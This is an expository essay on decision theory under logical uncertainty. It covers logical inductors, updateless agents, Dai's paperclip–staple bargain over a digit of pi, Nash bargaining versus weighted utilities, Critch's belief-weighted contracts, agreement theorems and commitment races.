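| Each day has a lowest bundle | $c(S\times\{n\})$ has a least element | The bank has a place to pay out winnings |

A trader then needs one algorithm for betting and another for dividing its unspent money among the bundles immediately above. Any structure that meets these conditions lets an early state price an arbitrarily long sentence on request.

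### What remains unproved

The prices on distant floors may still be worthless. A trader that keeps carrying all its money upstairs without spending any eventually loses it, because the bank can't check floors it never reaches and assumes the worst. The trader therefore has to leave some money behind as it climbs. If it starts with 8 dollars and leaves half of its remaining money on each floor, it has less than a thousandth of a cent after 20 floors. A more patient trader could carry more money past the 20th floor and set absurd prices higher up.

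A trader that has to wait a long time to get its money back can't bet often. Suppose it bets on sentences of up to $2^m$ symbols on day $m$ and gets its money back on day $2^m$. If it starts on day 2, it can next bet on days 4, 16 and 65,536, and it can't correct anything on the days between. Diffractor was nearly certain that, for any constant $k$, the inductor can in the limit give sensible prices on day $n$ to sentences of up to $kn$ symbols, and thought that this could be extended to any polynomial length. Diffractor stated these results from memory in the sequence, without proving them. Beliefs about much longer sentences may be garbage, so an agent must not let them influence its decisions much.

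The usual way of limiting that influence doesn't work in this market, because a trader can move a neglected price with a tiny bet. A badly informed trader could cheaply claim that thousands of future decisions have important effects on the present, and the agent might commit itself to terrible choices as a result. An auction would prevent this, because a bidder would have to stake a substantial sum on each claim and would soon run out of money. Diffractor had not worked out how to add an auction to the construction.

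The ban on using the prices of longer sentences also removes an argument that the theory relied on. An ordinary inductor's expected utility today must match what it expects its later estimate to be, or a trader could profit from the difference. In the hotel, the sentence about the later estimate may be longer, and then the trader can't use its price to bet on the shorter one. Merging the lower floors restores the argument only up to some fixed length. Diffractor had used an argument of this kind to show that an agent would want to rewrite itself to follow a particular rule, and found no replacement for the argument.

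Diffractor wrote that the attempt to formalise updateless decision theory "didn't quite succeed". *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* says that even the hotel construction was not enough to make the algorithm work with a logical inductor. The sequence's index lists five of ten planned posts, and the algorithm is planned for the eighth.

In their 2025 paper *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues first consider an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once. If payoffs depend only on the agent's effective behaviour, it gains nothing by modifying itself, because it could already have chosen the modified behaviour. They found this unsatisfying because a realistic agent has to trust later decisions that it can't predict.

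An agent that chooses each action separately is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice and chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets 10 dollars for choosing green both times, 5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the probability that it chose red the first time is above two-thirds, it chooses red again. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent has no reason to modify itself, assuming that these failures never occur. They call that assumption bold and unjustifiable, and look for weaker ones under which the agent has to reason about its own later decisions.

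## Paperclips and staples: a bargain over a digit already computed

In counterfactual mugging, one agent weighs its gain in one case against its loss in another, on terms set by Omega. Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) involves two agents with different goals, who have to work out the terms themselves. The paperclip maximiser, which readers nicknamed Clippy, cares only about how many paperclips exist, and the staple maximiser, nicknamed Staply, cares only about how many staples exist. Omega calculates the millionth digit of pi and uses its parity to decide which agent controls the universe and what the universe can produce.

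| Millionth digit | Who gets control | If the controller keeps control | If the controller hands it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | Clippy | $10^{10}$ paperclips | $10^{20}$ staples |
| Even | Staply | $10^{10}$ staples | $10^{20}$ paperclips |

Clippy wakes up in control. Omega tells it that the millionth decimal digit of pi is odd, and Clippy confirms this with its own calculation (the digit is 1). Staply then asks for control, arguing that before learning the digit, Clippy would have wanted a deal in which whoever got control handed it to the other.

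Slepnev's successor argument grew out of this problem, and *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* also starts from a variant of it.

### What the deal is worth

Let $q$ be Clippy's probability that the digit is even, before it knows. Without the deal, it expects $(1-q)\cdot10^{10}$ paperclips. With the deal, it expects $q\cdot10^{20}$. The deal is better whenever

$$q > \frac{1}{10^{10}+1}\approx 10^{-10}.$$

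If Clippy thinks the digit is equally likely to be odd or even, the deal raises its expected paperclips from $5\times10^{9}$ to $5\times10^{19}$. Even if Clippy is 99.9999999 per cent sure that the digit is odd, it still expects about ten times as many paperclips with the deal as without it. Staply gains too, unless it is almost certain that the digit is even.

These figures assume that twice as many paperclips are twice as good. One reader noticed an intuition for counting paperclips this way across the branches of a quantum universe, but by their logarithm when the uncertainty was about mathematics. The reader saw no justification for the difference, but the choice of scale affects the result. On a logarithmic scale, where $10^{10}$ paperclips count as 10, $10^{20}$ as 20 and none as 0, the threshold for $q$ rises to one third. The deal is still worth making at even odds, but a moderately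 strong hint that the digit is odd would now rule it out.

Once Clippy has calculated the digit, it can have $10^{10}$ paperclips by keeping control or none by handing it over, so a logical inductor agent that acts on its latest prices keeps control. An agent that chooses its policy from an early market hands control over, as long as that market gives an even digit a probability above about $10^{-10}$ and predicts that Staply would also hand over control.

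As in the repeated mugging, exploration doesn't teach logical inductor agents to cooperate, because an agent loses on the days it hands over control and gains on the days the other agent does. Suppose Clippy and Staply play every day with a new digit, and each hands over control only when it explores, on 1 per cent of the days when it has control. Clippy then averages about $5\times10^{9}$ paperclips a day from its own control and $5\times10^{17}$ from Staply's exploration. Nearly all its paperclips come from Staply handing over control, but neither agent has any reason to make a habit of doing so.

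### Whether to honour it

The case for handing over control is that Clippy would have agreed to the deal before it knew the digit. If it could have rewritten itself then, it would have become an agent that hands over control, so refusing now shows a lack of reflective consistency. Dai also asked whether, if Staply is wrong, Clippy should have refused the deal even before it knew the digit.

One reader thought that, if the two agents reason alike, Staply shouldn't need to ask. Clippy should hand over control as soon as it learns that the universe is better suited to staples, whether from Omega or from cosmological research. The reader found this conclusion counterintuitive, but suspected that this reaction came from dealing with humans, who can't be sure that they make decisions the same way.

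Another reader couldn't see how an agent that values only paperclips could conclude that Staply should be in charge. The world with an even digit is impossible, so Staply has nothing to give in return. Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, argues against such deals more generally. He accepts the case for binding oneself in advance, but sees no benefit in giving anything up for an agent that first considers the problem when it already knows the result. The extreme case is a deal with an agent that might have existed in its place, which he describes as insurance against never existing that "always arrives too late."

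Clippy is close to that extreme case. A reader pointed out that if Omega describes the set-up honestly, Clippy can tell that the digit is odd without calculating it, because only an odd digit could have given it control. If Clippy wakes up in control, it was never able to make the deal while the digit was still uncertain.

For the same reason, doubting its arithmetic doesn't give Clippy a reason to hand over control. It would have to suspect, as in Dai's argument about edited copies, that it is a simulation with false beliefs about pi, run by a Staply that is really in control. A probability above about $10^{-10}$ would be enough if Staply rewards cooperation. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* considers this kind of reason for behaving like an updateless agent and finds it messy. Simulating a very capable agent would take a lot of computation, and a less detailed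 simulation might choose differently. Clippy would also have to drop the assumption that Omega is honest.

### Nesov's changes of mind

Nesov at first thought that Clippy should keep control. On his account, agents coordinate by choosing a joint strategy using only what they all know. Each then applies that strategy to its own situation. In counterfactual mugging with a coin, the agent that sees heads and the agent that sees tails know different things, so both set aside the result of the toss when choosing the strategy. But Clippy and Staply can both calculate the digit, so they can use it to choose theirs. They then no longer consider the even case, and Staply has no bargaining power.

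Dai asked what Clippy should do if Omega first explained the set-up without revealing the digit, and offered to replace Clippy with an AI that would later hand over control. Nesov said that if he could calculate the digit later, he would do that before deciding. Dai answered that Clippy could calculate it later, but accepting the replacement now would give it an even chance of $10^{20}$ paperclips instead of an even chance of $10^{10}$. He asked which decision theory could justify refusing.

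Nesov conceded that he was confused and described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent decides what it would do if it turned out to have control. At even odds, Clippy's expected number of paperclips is:

| | Staply would hand over control | Staply would keep control |
|---|---|---|
| Clippy would hand over control | $5\times10^{19}$ | 0 |
| Clippy would keep control | $5\times10^{19}+5\times10^{9}$ | $5\times10^{9}$ |

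Before they know the digit, Clippy expects $5\times10^{9}$ more paperclips if it would keep control than if it would hand it over, whatever Staply would do. But both agents expect ten billion times as much if both would hand over control as if both would keep it. Once they know the digit, the dilemma disappears, because the agent in control chooses between $10^{10}$ and nothing, and the other has no choice to make. Nesov was troubled that learning the digit makes the expected outcome worse whether the digit is odd or even.

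He tried to restore the larger prize by counting four agents: Clippy and Staply in the real case, where the digit is odd, and their counterparts in the impossible case, where it is even. The impossible pair might know that they were impossible, but he thought they could still reason, just as one can reason in Peano arithmetic (PA) with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. The four don't agree on the digit, so by Nesov's rule they set it aside. They can then agree that whoever has control should hand it over.

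Then he returned to his first view. Only the agent in control can give away the $10^{20}$, and only the other agent can receive it. An agent that doesn't know which of the two it is might cooperate in case it turns out to lack control, but an agent that knows it has control has no such reason. On this view, knowledge strengthens one side and weakens the other, so the loss of the larger prize is not paradoxical. He withdrew this view too, in a note he added to the same comment.

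His last argument explains why an informed Clippy won't trade, but it doesn't answer Dai's question about a Clippy that can still replace itself. Dai said he was confused too. Nesov had compared the problem to agent simulates predictor, where the agent also loses money by taking too much information into account. Dai agreed, but found the right answer clearer in that problem. One difference is that agent simulates predictor is all-upside, while the bargain is mixed-upside.

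### What Staply would have done

The bargain seems to avoid the mugging's difficulty of predicting a choice in an impossible world, because Omega only calculates a digit and gives one of the agents control. A reader of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* thought the difficulty still arose, because to judge whether Staply's offer is fair, Clippy has to consider how Staply would have assessed it in the impossible world where Staply has control. Dai answered that this assessment is "part of the solution, not part of the problem specification".

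The bargain is therefore well defined without any edited programs or false arithmetic, but Clippy still needs to work out Staply's choice in order to solve it. Let $r$ be the probability that Staply would hand over control if Clippy would, and $s$ the probability that it would do so if Clippy wouldn't. At even odds before the calculation, being willing to hand over control is the better policy when

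$$\tfrac12(r-s)\cdot10^{20} > \tfrac12\cdot10^{10}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad r-s>10^{-10}.$$

With prizes this large, Clippy needs to know only that its choice and Staply's are very slightly linked, not that Staply is a copy of itself. One reader's view that there is no point in trading with Staply if its algorithm is unknown is therefore too strict. Such a slight link would be hard to measure, though, because each agent would have control only in a case that is impossible from the other's point of view. The comparison of proof lengths that readers proposed for the mugging might help, but nobody in the discussion worked it out for two agents reasoning about each other.

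### How much to pretend not to know

Dai asked whether Clippy, if it should honour a deal it would have made without knowing the millionth digit, should also honour one it would have made without knowing the first digit, or without knowing that 1 + 1 = 2. Armstrong's example lies between these. His version of the mugging uses the fact that 17 × 19 = 323, which most people are uncertain about for a moment. During that moment an agent could in principle commit to paying, but Armstrong thinks it should simply check the multiplication. If a moment of ignorance were enough to make a deal binding, nearly every calculation could give rise to a binding deal.

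Nesov's rule about shared knowledge seems to stop this regress, since everybody knows that 1 + 1 = 2 and nobody has to set it aside. But the result depends on who counts as a party. If only the actual Clippy and Staply count, both know the digit, and Clippy keeps control. If their impossible counterparts count too, the four don't share that knowledge, and Clippy hands over control. Once impossible agents can take part, one could also admit agents who believe that 1 + 1 = 3, and the rule doesn't settle which impossible agents to include.

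Another reader proposed that an AI need not ignore anything its programmer knew. An agent should make its most general commitment as early as it can, and an AI's first opportunity comes when somebody writes its program. If the programmer was unsure about the millionth digit, the AI may act as if it were unsure too, but it need not ignore the first digit, which the programmer knew. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* reaches a similar result for an agent that rewrites itself, and doubts that there is any compelling reason for the agent to ignore mathematical facts it knew from the start.

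This is the most usable stopping point for someone building an agent, but where it falls depends on the stakes, so the designer can treat a fact as settled for one bargain and not for another. Suppose the designer has looked up the millionth digit, found that it is odd, and allows a one-in-a-million chance of a misprint. If Staply would reciprocate, an agent that hands over control yields an expected $10^{14}$ paperclips and one that keeps it yields about $10^{10}$, so the designer should still build the one that hands over control. If the larger prize were $10^{40}$, a doubt of just over one in $10^{30}$ would be enough to justify the same choice.

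Another approach is to ask how Omega chose its question. One reader suggested that if Omega uses a quantum coin to pick one of the first 84 digits of pi, Clippy should hand over control. Exactly 42 of those digits are odd, counting the initial 3, so each agent had an equal chance of control even if both have memorized all 84. If Omega instead searched for a position with an odd digit, the answer depends on its motives, as some readers also said of the mugging. This approach avoids the regress because Clippy only has to imagine that Omega picked a different question, but it gives no answer when Omega always intended to ask about the millionth digit.

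A reader of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* would have handed over control for a reason unrelated to pi. If a vast number of such games take place in parallel universes, a staple maximiser has control in about half of them and can make far more paperclips than staples, so Clippy can trade with Staplys that really exist. The argument would still work if Omega did no mathematics and made the offer to the first two suitable agents it found.

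But the two agents' goals must not be directly opposed. If Clippy wanted as many paperclips and as few staples as possible, an equal win for an agent with the opposite goal in another universe would cancel each of Clippy's wins. The reader also wondered what would happen if Clippy wanted pieces of paper stating that the millionth digit of pi is odd. Clippy's goal would then be tied to the fact that decides who gets control, so we could no longer assume that the roles are reversed equally often.

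In the original discussion, Nesov objected to a similar argument, that about half of all such mathematical coins fall each way, so an agent that always cooperates does better over many games. He said this brings in players from other games, while an agent that keeps control gets the whole prize in each particular game. If a game can't be isolated from the others, he thought, the problem should state which games are included. His objection is fair if the other games are being used to settle Dai's problem as written. But an actual agent would have to decide how likely those other games are, and at these stakes even a small probability could justify handing over control.

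### Contracts between agents that know different things

In a comment on *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, Nesov later proposed a way to do without a single correct state of ignorance. He treats the problem as one of acausal trade, in which agents coordinate by reasoning about one another even though they can't interact. An updateless agent already coordinates this way with its counterparts in other situations, because they all follow a shared policy. Nesov extends the idea to agents with different preferences, priors or amounts of mathematical knowledge. These agents negotiate many contracts of limited scope rather than all adopting one global policy, and each acts on the contracts it has joined.

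In his example, agent O knows that the 100th digit of pi is odd, a hypothetical agent E knows that it is even, and agent U doesn't know the digit. O has no reason to deal with E directly, because E can't exist. But U can't rule E out, so U has a reason to consider E's interests. O has a reason to consider U, so O may have to consider E's position as U understands it.

In the bargain, Clippy in control corresponds to O, and the Staply that would have had control after an even digit corresponds to E. Clippy might then hand over control to satisfy a less informed agent whose cooperation it wants, even if Clippy values nothing in the impossible world. This also limits how much Clippy has to pretend not to know. To make a contract that ignores the fact that 1 + 1 = 2, it would need to find an agent that doesn't know this fact, can still reason about contracts, and is worth dealing with.

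It is unclear what the less informed agent, U, can offer. If U is Clippy's earlier self, it no longer exists when Clippy chooses, so it cannot withhold anything if Clippy refuses. Clippy then faces the original question of whether to keep a commitment it would have made. If U is a separate agent, it may calculate the digit itself and lose its reason to act on Staply's behalf. Armstrong allows that honouring such deals could become worthwhile if a large network of agents had committed to enforcing them. Without such enforcement, Nesov's contracts give an informed Clippy little reason to give up $10^{10}$ paperclips.

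## Contracts between parties who disagree about a calculation

*A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* also describes two people who, unlike Clippy and Staply, can sign a contract while they are still uncertain. They are building an AI together and have to choose its goals before they know how powerful it will be or how efficiently it can serve each of them. Some of this uncertainty is logical, since enough calculation would resolve it. Dai describes two options. The builders can agree now on a weighted average of their utility functions, although the weights will probably look wrong once the AI's abilities are known. Or they can program in both functions separately and let the AI set the weights later by a formal bargaining rule.

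### Weights now or a bargaining rule later

Call the builders A and B. With fixed weights, the AI maximises

$$w_A U_A + w_B U_B, \qquad w_A + w_B = 1.$$

The best-known bargaining rule, the Nash solution, maximises the product of the two parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement, $d_A$ and $d_B$:

$$(U_A - d_A)(U_B - d_B).$$

Suppose that one unit of a resource turns out to make either 10 units of A's good or 1 unit of B's, and that neither party gets anything without an agreement. If A receives a share $x$ of the resource, the equally weighted sum of the two outputs is $\tfrac12(1+9x)$, which is highest when A gets everything. The Nash product is $10x(1-x)$, which is highest when each party gets half the resource. A then has 5 units of its good and B has 0.5.

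The Nash split stays the same if B counts its good in tenths, because this only multiplies the product by ten. The weighted sum does change, so the parties have to decide how much of A's good is worth one unit of B's. They could put both utility functions on a common scale, for example by giving them equal variance. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, argues against choosing a compromise this way because it can leave a party worse off than it would be with no compromise.

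The Nash rule seems better for B, but both parties may do worse if they wait to apply it. Suppose that the whole resource will be worth 10 to one party and 1 to the other, and that when they sign, A and B are equally likely to be the one who values it more. Equal weights give the whole resource to whoever can use it better, so each party expects 5. If they instead apply the Nash rule once they know the facts, half the resource always goes to the party that gets less from it. Each party then gets 5 half the time and 0.5 half the time, an average of 2.75. The loss comes from waiting, since the Nash rule also picks the contract worth 5 to each if it is applied at signing to the parties' *expected* utilities.

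De Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2019), in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, find the same problem in commercial contracts. In their example, a laptop maker and a chip supplier will divide a profit. If the laptop's components are old, the profit is $12 million with either chip. If they are new, it is $9 million with an old chip and $15 million with a new one. Each firm knows whether its own technology is new and thinks there is a 50% chance that the other's is. The supplier is risk-averse, and if the firms apply the Nash rule after both technologies are revealed, it gets a third of the profit. This is $4 million or $3 million for a supplier with an old chip, and $4 million or $5 million for one with a new chip. A flat payment of $3.5 million for an old chip and $4.5 million for a new one would cost the maker the same on average and spare the supplier the risk.

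If the supplier's utility is the square root of its money, avoiding that risk is worth only about 18,000 dollars to a supplier with an old chip. But de Clippel and his co-authors show that in almost all bargaining problems with smoothly curved trade-offs, applying the Nash rule afterwards wastes something the parties could have shared at signing.

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, identified the rules that avoid such timing effects. A rule that wastes nothing and gives the same expected result whether people apply it before or after the uncertainty resolves must maximise a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. Rules that equalise the parties' gains are also allowed if the requirement is only that nobody loses on average by settling early and that removing unchosen options doesn't change the choice. *Linear and Utilitarian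 Choice Functions* (2022) completes the first result for two people, adding that the weighted-sum rule must break ties in an egalitarian way. A tie would arise in the ten-to-one example if one unit of B's good counted as much as ten of A's, since every division would then have the same total.

Fixed weights can still be a bad deal for a party that is unlikely to be the productive one. If B has probability $q$ of being productive, it expects $10q$ under equal weights and $0.5+4.5q$ under the later Nash rule. B should therefore prefer the later rule if $q$ is below 1/11, and this threshold is higher if ending up with nothing would be especially bad for B. Above the threshold, weights that look wrong afterwards may still have been a good bargain for B when it agreed to them.

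A reader of Dai's post applied the example to conflicting desires within one person, suggesting that logical uncertainty is a reason not to merge them into a single utility function until the person knows more. Another reader replied that keeping them separate is the safe default anyway, because one shouldn't discard information without knowing it is irrelevant. That is a good reason to store both utility functions, but the AI can do so and still follow a contract its builders signed early.

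### Building a bet into the contract

So far, A and B have agreed on the odds. Now suppose they have 100 units to share, each wants as many as possible, and they disagree about whether a digit is even. A assigns probability 0.8 to the digit being even, and B assigns 0.2. If they split the units equally, each gets 50. But if they sign a contract that gives A everything if the digit is even and B everything if it is odd, each expects 80.

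If they don't bet with each other, an outsider can profit from their disagreement. A bookmaker could sell A a claim to 100 units if the digit is even, and sell B a claim to 100 units if it is odd, charging each of them 70. Both would think the price was low, and the bookmaker would take in 140 and pay out 100.

Critch (2017) derived the general form of such contracts in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*. In his setting, two parties choose a policy for a machine that will act for both. They could be a couple buying a domestic robot or two nations building a powerful AI. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy would make one party better off without making the other worse off, where each party judges by its own beliefs.

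For a single digit, the derivation is short. Let $a_o$ be what the machine does after outcome $o$, which is even or odd. Because the parties can also choose between policies at random, the pairs of expected utilities they can reach form a convex set. Every Pareto optimal policy therefore maximises a weighted sum of the two expectations, for some weights that are not negative. That sum can be rearranged by outcome:

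$$\sum_o\Big[w_A P_A(o)\,U_A(a_o) + w_B P_B(o)\,U_B(a_o)\Big].$$

Each bracket involves only one outcome, so the machine can maximise it separately. After an even digit, it should multiply A's original weight by 0.8 and B's by 0.2. After an odd digit, it should swap these multipliers. If the original weights are equal, A counts four times as much as B after an even digit and a quarter as much after an odd one.

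If each party cares only about its expected number of units, a four-to-one advantage decides everything. If extra units matter less to someone who already has many, the bet is smaller:

| How each party values $x$ units | A's units if even | A's units if odd | Units each expects by its own odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to $x$ | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| By the square root of $x$ | 94.1 | 5.9 | 76.5 |
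| By the logarithm of $x$ | 80 | 20 | 68 |

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) show why fixed weights can't achieve this. Alice and Bob value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If their robot gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 27, compared with 20 from sharing. If the robot uses fixed weights, the colour doesn't affect which division it ranks highest. It always shares the cake if Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds. Below that range Bob gets all of it, and above it Alice does. Even when two options tie and the robot uses the colour to choose between them, at least one of Alice and Bob expects no more than 20.

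If the machine makes many observations, the adjustments multiply. At step $i$, party $j$'s expected utility has the weight

$$w_j\,P_j\big(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i})\big),$$

where the second factor is the probability that $j$ gave at signing to everything the machine has observed, given the actions it took. For example, suppose A gives each of ten digits an independent 0.8 chance of being even and B gives each 0.2. If seven are even and three are odd, A's weight grows by a factor of $4^7/4^3=256$ relative to B's. The machine also uses each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action would serve that party. If the parties have the same beliefs, the weights never move, and the rule reduces to the fixed weighted sum that the economist John Harsanyi recommended.

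Critch points out that the calculation looks like Bayesian updating on a hidden coin that determines whether A or B is right about both facts and values. The machine comes to favour the *goals* of the party whose *predictions* were better, even though nobody assumed that good forecasters deserve more. The parties would agree to this in advance because each expects its own predictions to be better.

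Pareto optimality alone doesn't make a contract acceptable. A policy that ignores B completely can be Pareto optimal, but B would reject it if it had a better alternative. The Nash rule can pick out an acceptable contract. In the 100-unit example, with zero as the result of disagreement, applying the rule to the parties' expectations selects the contract that each expects to be worth 80. Neither of Dai's original options singles out that contract. Fixed equal weights rank all divisions of the units equally, whatever the digit turns out to be, and a Nash bargain struck after the digit is known divides the units equally.

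A more basic objection is that betting creates no extra units. A and B each expect 80, but there are only 100 to share, so at least one of them has a poor estimate of the odds. The objection is stronger if they value units by their logarithm. By its own beliefs, each then values the contract that gives it 80 or 20 units the same as a certain 60.6. Someone who thought the digit was equally likely to be even or odd would value either side of that contract the same as a certain 40 units, which is less than the 50 each party would get from an equal split.

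Whether to approve such a contract depends on when one applies the Pareto principle (that a group should respect its members' unanimous preferences). Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish applying it before and after uncertainty resolves. They also stress that the theorems used to justify adding up utilities don't extend well to people who form their own subjective probabilities. Critch's rule applies the principle beforehand, even when the parties agree only because they disagree about the facts. That seems right for two parties negotiating for themselves, but their agreement is a weak reason for an outsider to say that the bet made them better off.

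Differences in belief don't always help parties trade. In Treutlein's model of cooperation between distant agents who cannot communicate, agents may disagree about how common each kind of agent is. An agent that thinks others with different goals are less likely to exist expects to gain less from helping them. With square-root utilities, the gains from trade are roughly proportional to the square of that probability. A and B, by contrast, can profit from their disagreement because their contract can depend on the disputed fact.

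### When either side can calculate the answer

Nobody can look at the cake before it arrives, but A and B may be able to calculate the digit before they sign. Suppose that A does so secretly and that B will accept any contract it considers at least as good as the equal split. If the digit is even, A proposes the original bet and collects all 100 units. If it is odd, A offers B all 100 units for an even digit and 37.5 for an odd one. B values this at

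$$0.2\times100+0.8\times37.5=50$$

units and accepts, and A collects 62.5. Before calculating, A would expect this plan to bring in $0.8\times100+0.2\times62.5=92.5$ units, so it would pay up to 12.5 units to learn the digit secretly. By B's odds, A's plan reduces B's expected share from 80 units to 30.

B should therefore consider why A is offering the bet. Suppose B thinks there is a probability $c$ that A has already calculated the digit, and that A would then bet on even only if the digit was even. An offer to bet on even leaves B with an expected

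$$100\times\frac{0.8(1-c)}{0.2+0.8(1-c)}$$

units. This is 80 if A certainly hasn't calculated the digit and about 67 if there is an even chance that it has. If $c$ is above 0.75, the bet is worth less to B than an equal split, and B should refuse it. An offer to bet on odd would be even more revealing, because an A that hadn't calculated the digit would want to bet on even.

B could also calculate the digit. If both parties do and each knows that the other has, they have nothing left to bet on, and each gets half the units minus the cost of the calculation. Judging by their earlier odds, both would have preferred to sign a contract before either calculated anything. Each therefore has a reason to hurry, which creates a danger of hasty commitments.

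Critch's theorem avoids these difficulties by assuming that the parties' beliefs are common knowledge (each knows what the other believes, each knows that the other knows this, and so on) and that neither wants to revise its beliefs any further. Critch accepts that this is unrealistic if Alice knows that Bob has made observations she hasn't. She might then give up some of her weight in exchange for his information. He suggests that each party could state its probability as a function of the other's, and that they could then look for a pair of probabilities that satisfies both functions.

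Suppose A and B each move halfway from their original probability to the other's final one. A's final probability of an even digit is then $a=0.4+b/2$ and B's is $b=0.1+a/2$, which gives $a=0.6$ and $b=0.4$. The bet is now worth 60 units to each, down from 80. If each instead adopts the other's final probability, every pair with $a=b$ is a solution and the method doesn't pick one. Critch notes that such multiple solutions raise many questions.

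The parties also have to state their probabilities honestly. In the logarithmic case, A's share after each outcome is its stated probability divided by the sum of both parties' stated probabilities. If A believes 0.8 and B honestly states 0.2, A does best by stating 0.6. A then gets 75 units if the digit is even and 33.3 if it is odd. A considers this as good as a certain 63.8 units, compared with 60.6 if it is honest. The contract's value to B falls from 60.6 to 54.8. Critch lists designing a method that rewards honest reporting as an open problem.

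### Which results cover bounded reasoners

The theorem in Critch and Russell, its 2017 predecessor, and the bargaining result of de Clippel and colleagues are proved only for Bayesian parties, who have complete probability distributions and update them by conditioning. The usual theory also assumes that such parties are logically omniscient, so they would already know every digit of pi and have nothing to dispute. One can treat a digit as an ordinary unknown with probability 0.8, as in the example, but only by assuming that nobody will calculate it before signing.

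Bayesian parties can't always disagree in the way the theorem requires. As *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) restates Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem, two Bayesians who start from the same correct prior must have equal estimates of something if their current estimates are common knowledge. If A's estimate of 0.8 and B's estimate of 0.2 were common knowledge, they could keep them only if they had different priors. For a mathematical fact, it isn't clear what the shared prior would be, since nobody has found a satisfactory logical prior.

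*The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two Bayesians with a common prior can very probably bring their estimates within $\varepsilon$ of each other by exchanging only on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ bits, however much each of them knows. For a gap of 0.05, $1/\varepsilon^2$ is 400. The paper also gives a protocol that agents with limited computing power can imitate well enough that nobody examining their knowledge and messages could tell them from perfect Bayesians. This result applies better to real reasoners, but it still assumes a common prior.

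*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) replaces Bayesian rationality with a requirement only for forms of calibration that efficient algorithms can achieve, and it recovers the same bounds on how quickly the parties agree. Roughly, a forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the events it gives probability 0.8 happen. Calibration is a property of a long series of forecasts, so it would help parties who sign many contracts more than A and B, who dispute one digit once.

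Hanson's *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?* (2003) considers agents who share a prior and would like to be Bayesians but can't do all the necessary computation. If they agree that their estimates satisfy certain easily checked consistency conditions, they can knowingly disagree about a quantity only if they also disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error that doesn't depend on the state of the world. If this applies to A and B, their bet on the digit amounts to a bet on whose estimates are more reliable.

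None of these results was proved for logical inductors. At signing, an inductor's prices can replace $P_A$ and $P_B$ in the calculation for a single digit, as long as its prices for "even" and "odd" add up to 1 and it values contracts at those prices. The version with many observations also requires a party's later beliefs to be its beliefs at signing, conditioned on what the machine observes, but an inductor's prices also change because its traders have had longer to compute. Critch mentioned logical inductors only as a possible starting point for extending the theorem to machines that others can copy or simulate.

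Two inductors that reason from the same axioms eventually agree about every digit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) reports that each sentence's price converges and that the limiting prices form a coherent probability distribution consistent with the axioms. Since the axioms settle whether a given digit is even, both inductors' prices for the claim that it is even must converge to the same value, either 0 or 1. They can keep disagreeing about sentences the axioms leave open, but a contract can't settle a bet on such a sentence unless the parties have another way to find the answer.

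This convergence doesn't limit how far apart the parties' prices may be when they sign. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al.) proves that a logical inductor remains one if someone changes its prices on any finite number of days. A price of 0.8 today is therefore as compatible with the definition as a price of 0.2, and the theory doesn't limit how long a price may stay wrong.

In a long series of such contracts, however, the inductors would have less to bet on. Suppose each contract depends on whether an ever more remote digit of pi is even. Suppose also that half of these digits are even, and that no efficient method, even one that can consult the inductor's prices, finds a subsequence with a different frequency. The same group proved that the inductor's price for each new digit, on the day its turn comes, then approaches one half. If this holds for both A and B, they will stop disagreeing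 long before either can calculate the digits.

Unequal computing power can restore the disagreement. Suppose A and B run the same inductor, but A has run it for a million days and B for only a thousand. A may have calculated a digit that B still prices at one half. If B knows how A got its price, B can adopt it as its own future opinion, which leaves them nothing to bet on. If A runs a different inductor, B can't assume it would later reach A's price, but it still has reason to be suspicious when A proposes a bet. The parties could protect themselves by choosing a digit that neither can calculate until after they sign. But if both have learned to price such digits at one half, neither expects to gain from the bet.

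## Bargaining demands fixed before the calculation is done

The two builders could sign a contract before either knew the digit. Agents that haven't met can't do that, but each can fix its own demand in advance. Each would then need to calculate the other's demand, which is a mathematical fact if the other agent is a program.

Suppose two agents have to share a prize, and each can either insist on the larger part or yield:

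| | The other yields | The other insists |
|---|---|---|
| The agent yields | 3 each | 1 for the agent, 4 for the other |
| The agent insists | 4 for the agent, 1 for the other | 0 each |

This is a version of Chicken. If the agent thinks the other will yield with probability $p$, whatever the agent does, insisting has an expected payoff of $4p$ and yielding has one of $3p+(1-p)=1+2p$. Insisting is therefore better when $p$ is above one half. But an agent that has worked out that the other will insist does better to yield, because yielding then gives 1 and insisting gives 0. An agent that will insist therefore benefits if the other works this out.

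*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what follows when both agents see this. It considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about, for example whether somebody arranged them as a threat. It calls such agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and not retaliate, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputation. The first of two such agents to commit gets 4 and leaves the other with 1, so each wants to commit before it learns what the other has done.

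Each agent learns about the other through its own reasoning, and it moves "first" if it commits before that reasoning reveals the other's commitment. Clock time doesn't matter, so an agent built years after its rival can still move first if the rival predicts its commitment before choosing.

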